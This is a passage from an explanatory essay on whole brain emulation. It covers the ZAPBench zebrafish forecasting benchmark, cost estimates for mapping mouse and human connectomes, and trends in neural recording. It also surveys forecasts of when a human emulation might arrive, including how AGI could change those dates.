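Researchers also lack an agreed way to tell whether an emulation is accurate. The most developed test is ZAPBench, the 2025 benchmark in which a program forecasts 30 seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity from the previous ten seconds. Its data come from two hours of recordings from one larva. The fish's head was fixed, but sensors on its motor nerves detected its attempts to swim, and the scene in front of it moved accordingly. It went through nine tasks, with stimuli including moving stripes, drifting dots and flashes of light.

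The score is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual activity, so lower scores are better. If a program predicts 0.2 and 0.5 for two neurons and the actual values are 0.3 and 0.3, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, and the score is 0.15.

The first results were mixed. One group of programs used a separate activity trace for each neuron, while another program forecast the raw three-dimensional video of the brain without first dividing it into cells. The video program did better than the others when given only a short stretch of earlier activity, and about as well when given a longer one. On the ninth task, which the developers had kept out of the training, it predicted the next second better than the more distant future. Training it first on two other fish didn't help. This matters for emulation because researchers hope to pool data from many animals, though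 one failed attempt is little evidence of whether that can work.

None of these programs used the fish's wiring. The benchmark's developers are mapping the same larva's brain, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring map, or connectome, in about a year. Researchers could then test whether using the real wiring improves a model's forecasts. The programs also received no data on what the fish was seeing, so part of their error may come from events that no model of the brain alone could predict.

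Tests of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because a model can pass them even if its internal workings differ from the brain's. A simulated zebrafish called simZFish steadies itself against a current using the motion of the scene around it, and a robot with the same control system did this in real moving water. But each unit in simZFish's simulated brain represents the average activity of a population of neurons, so the model is far from an emulation.

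Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose a set of tests that combines forecasts of neural activity, behaviour in a virtual body, and responses to experiments that switch neurons on or off. The switching experiments are probably the most informative, because they expose the hidden differences that degeneracy creates. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the tests to ImageNet, which helped AI researchers measure progress without settling what intelligence is.

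### What it costs to map a mouse brain

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper, but recent zebrafish work still cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons are also harder to map than fish neurons. Correcting the local branches of one large cell in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours of work, or $400 at $10 an hour.

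The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome in 2023. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons contrasts its figures with his own, which are 70 to 200 times lower:

| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading | $100 million |
| Time | up to 17 years | about 5 years |

Schons's estimate depends on three recent advances:

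- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal size with a polymer, so that researchers can use light microscopes, which are cheaper than electron microscopes.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour. Software can then match pieces of the same cell.
- PATHFINDER, Google's tracing software, does much of the error correction.

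Each advance is real, but the estimate assumes that they will all work across a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, describe the difficulties. Viruses carry the barcodes into cells, but one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of the cells when injected into the bloodstream. Nobody has shown that barcoding captures most neurons and synapses. PATHFINDER sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality electron microscope images, but the gain may be smaller on images of expanded tissue.

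At the rate Schons gives for PATHFINDER, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If these are computer hours, 170 copies of the program could finish in five years. If they are hours of human work with the program's help, they would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, leaving little of his budget for imaging.

Other researchers estimate another 10 to 15 years for the mouse, according to the MIT McGovern Institute. That seems more realistic than five, since it leaves time to combine methods that have mostly worked separately.

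### Whether the cost trend reaches a human brain

Schons's figure for the mouse works out to about $1.40 per neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of about $1 by 2030. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to $100 over about 40 years, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, it would reach $1 around 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

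AI could speed up the trend considerably by making proofreading cheaper, since it makes up most of the cost. But the Wellcome Trust's imaging costs alone come to $3 or $4 per neuron, so the projection also depends on much cheaper microscopy.

Even at $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. Scaling Schons's mouse budget up by volume gives about $240 billion. At present speeds, photographing a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage estimated to exist in 2025. The best compression methods could shrink them more than a hundredfold.

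### How fast recording is improving

Zanichelli and colleagues measure recording capacity by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second, capped at 200. By this measure, capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Their shorter summary gives a slower rate for data collection in general, fivefold per decade since the 1980s. According to the Allen Institute, the number of neurons recorded has grown a hundredfold in 25 years.

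The fast zebrafish recording of 2023 had a capacity of about 6 million measurements a second (30,000 neurons × 200 measurements each). Raising its coverage from 30% to 90% would require three times that capacity, which would take four to seven years at these rates. It is therefore reasonable to expect a nearly complete, spike-by-spike recording of a larval zebrafish by about 2030.

Recording a full mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second, about 2,300 times as many as a zebrafish brain, and a human brain would require nearly 3 million times as many as the zebrafish. Even if recording capacity kept growing a hundredfold every 17 years, it would not reach the level needed for a mouse until the early 2050s, or for a human until the late 2070s. These dates are too optimistic because the calculation starts from a transparent fish and ignores how light scatters in opaque tissue.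 An emulation that arrived sooner would have to infer brain function instead of recording it in full.

### Forecasts of a human emulation

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, if models of neurons' electrical behaviour proved detailed enough. Their estimates of the computing power required ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much detail was necessary. If computers doubled in power every two years, they would take a century to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

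*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates a range of dates from this uncertainty. Sandberg ran the same calculation many times, with different random values for the computing power needed, the money available, the progress of scanning and the understanding of neuroscience, and recorded when all the requirements were met. He found a significant chance of an emulation before 2064, if one is feasible. In the runs with early dates, a less detailed emulation was usually enough, while late dates more often came from a shortage of computing power.

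More recent forecasts are vaguer. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades", though not in the next few years. The emulation he has in mind is a digital brain in a virtual body that behaves indistinguishably from a real one, and he expects it to depend on further breakthroughs and an industrial-scale effort. He bases this forecast on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and conversations with over 50 researchers.

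In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". It expected full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly in three to eight years. It said that emulating the human brain would take something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money, and that scientists would still have to infer what some neurons do.

The agreement between these two forecasts adds little confidence because they are not independent. The Allen Institute's article is about the survey that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-wrote it.

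A recent survey of experts asked a different question. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people in February and March 2025 when a computer system would first be capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The group included specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Their median estimates were:

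| By | Probability of a digital mind |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The probabilities in the table are for any digital mind, which could be a conscious chatbot as well as a conscious emulation of a human. The participants judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be AI based on machine learning. Their probabilities for a conscious human emulation should therefore be lower than those in the table, perhaps much lower. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

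### Claims of an early arrival

Henry Markram's ten-year deadline for simulating a human brain passed in 2019. Eon Systems set a similarly ambitious deadline in March 2026, when it said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. To meet even the minimal criteria for an emulation, it would need an accurate connectome of the whole mouse brain by spring 2028. Nobody has one, and even on Schons's optimistic schedule, producing one would take about five years. Eon could run a model with inferred wiring by then, but the Fugaku simulation already models the mouse cortex that way.

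On present trends, a human emulation before 2040 is very unlikely. The cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped so far is less than a millionth of a whole brain, and by September 2025 people had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Researchers would also need time to validate their methods on a fish, a fly and a mouse before risking tens of billions of dollars on a human brain.

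Forecasts for small animals are more plausible. Emulating a fly or zebrafish within three to eight years is consistent with the trend in neural recording and with the connectomes that exist or are nearly ready. It could take longer if peptides or learning prove essential, since researchers have barely begun to measure either across a whole brain.

### How advanced AI could change the dates

People have mainly done the research behind these trends. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, could speed up that research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median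 forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, reports that without AGI, experts forecast a human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. It says these forecasts generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. With AGI, it predicts an emulation within several years, but probably not within months.

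The essay argues that AI can remove delays in software but not in the laboratory. Tracing neurons, correcting errors and designing experiments could become almost free. Someone would still have to preserve the brain, treat it with chemicals and photograph it, which takes months even with thousands of microscopes. Researchers would have to try the whole procedure on mice first, because a mistake on the human brain would be irreversible. They would also have to grow neurons and measure how their synapses change, unless simulations of molecules could replace most of those experiments. The author gives six months as a very optimistic minimum and thinks more than a year is more realistic.

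The argument is convincing about the order of events but less so about the exact number of years, because the author used an AI model extensively for the calculations and nobody knows how many synapse measurements an emulation needs. A very capable AI might also infer more from less data, but it would need to test its inferences on real brains, which takes time.

If an emulation followed AGI by several years, it would arrive between the late 2030s and the early 2050s, based on the dates in the RAND review. That could be earlier than Schons or the Allen Institute expect, but only if someone spent tens of billions of dollars on it. Human-level AI would already exist by then, so this scenario doesn't support the idea that brain emulation will produce it first.

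The essay also estimates that each of the first emulations would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors like Nvidia's H100, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run up to five times faster than a living brain. At top speed, an hour of the emulation's experience would cost $4,000 to $16,000. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 41 people answered *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, a question about the same cost. Their combined estimate was $5,306, with a range from about $90 to $236,000.
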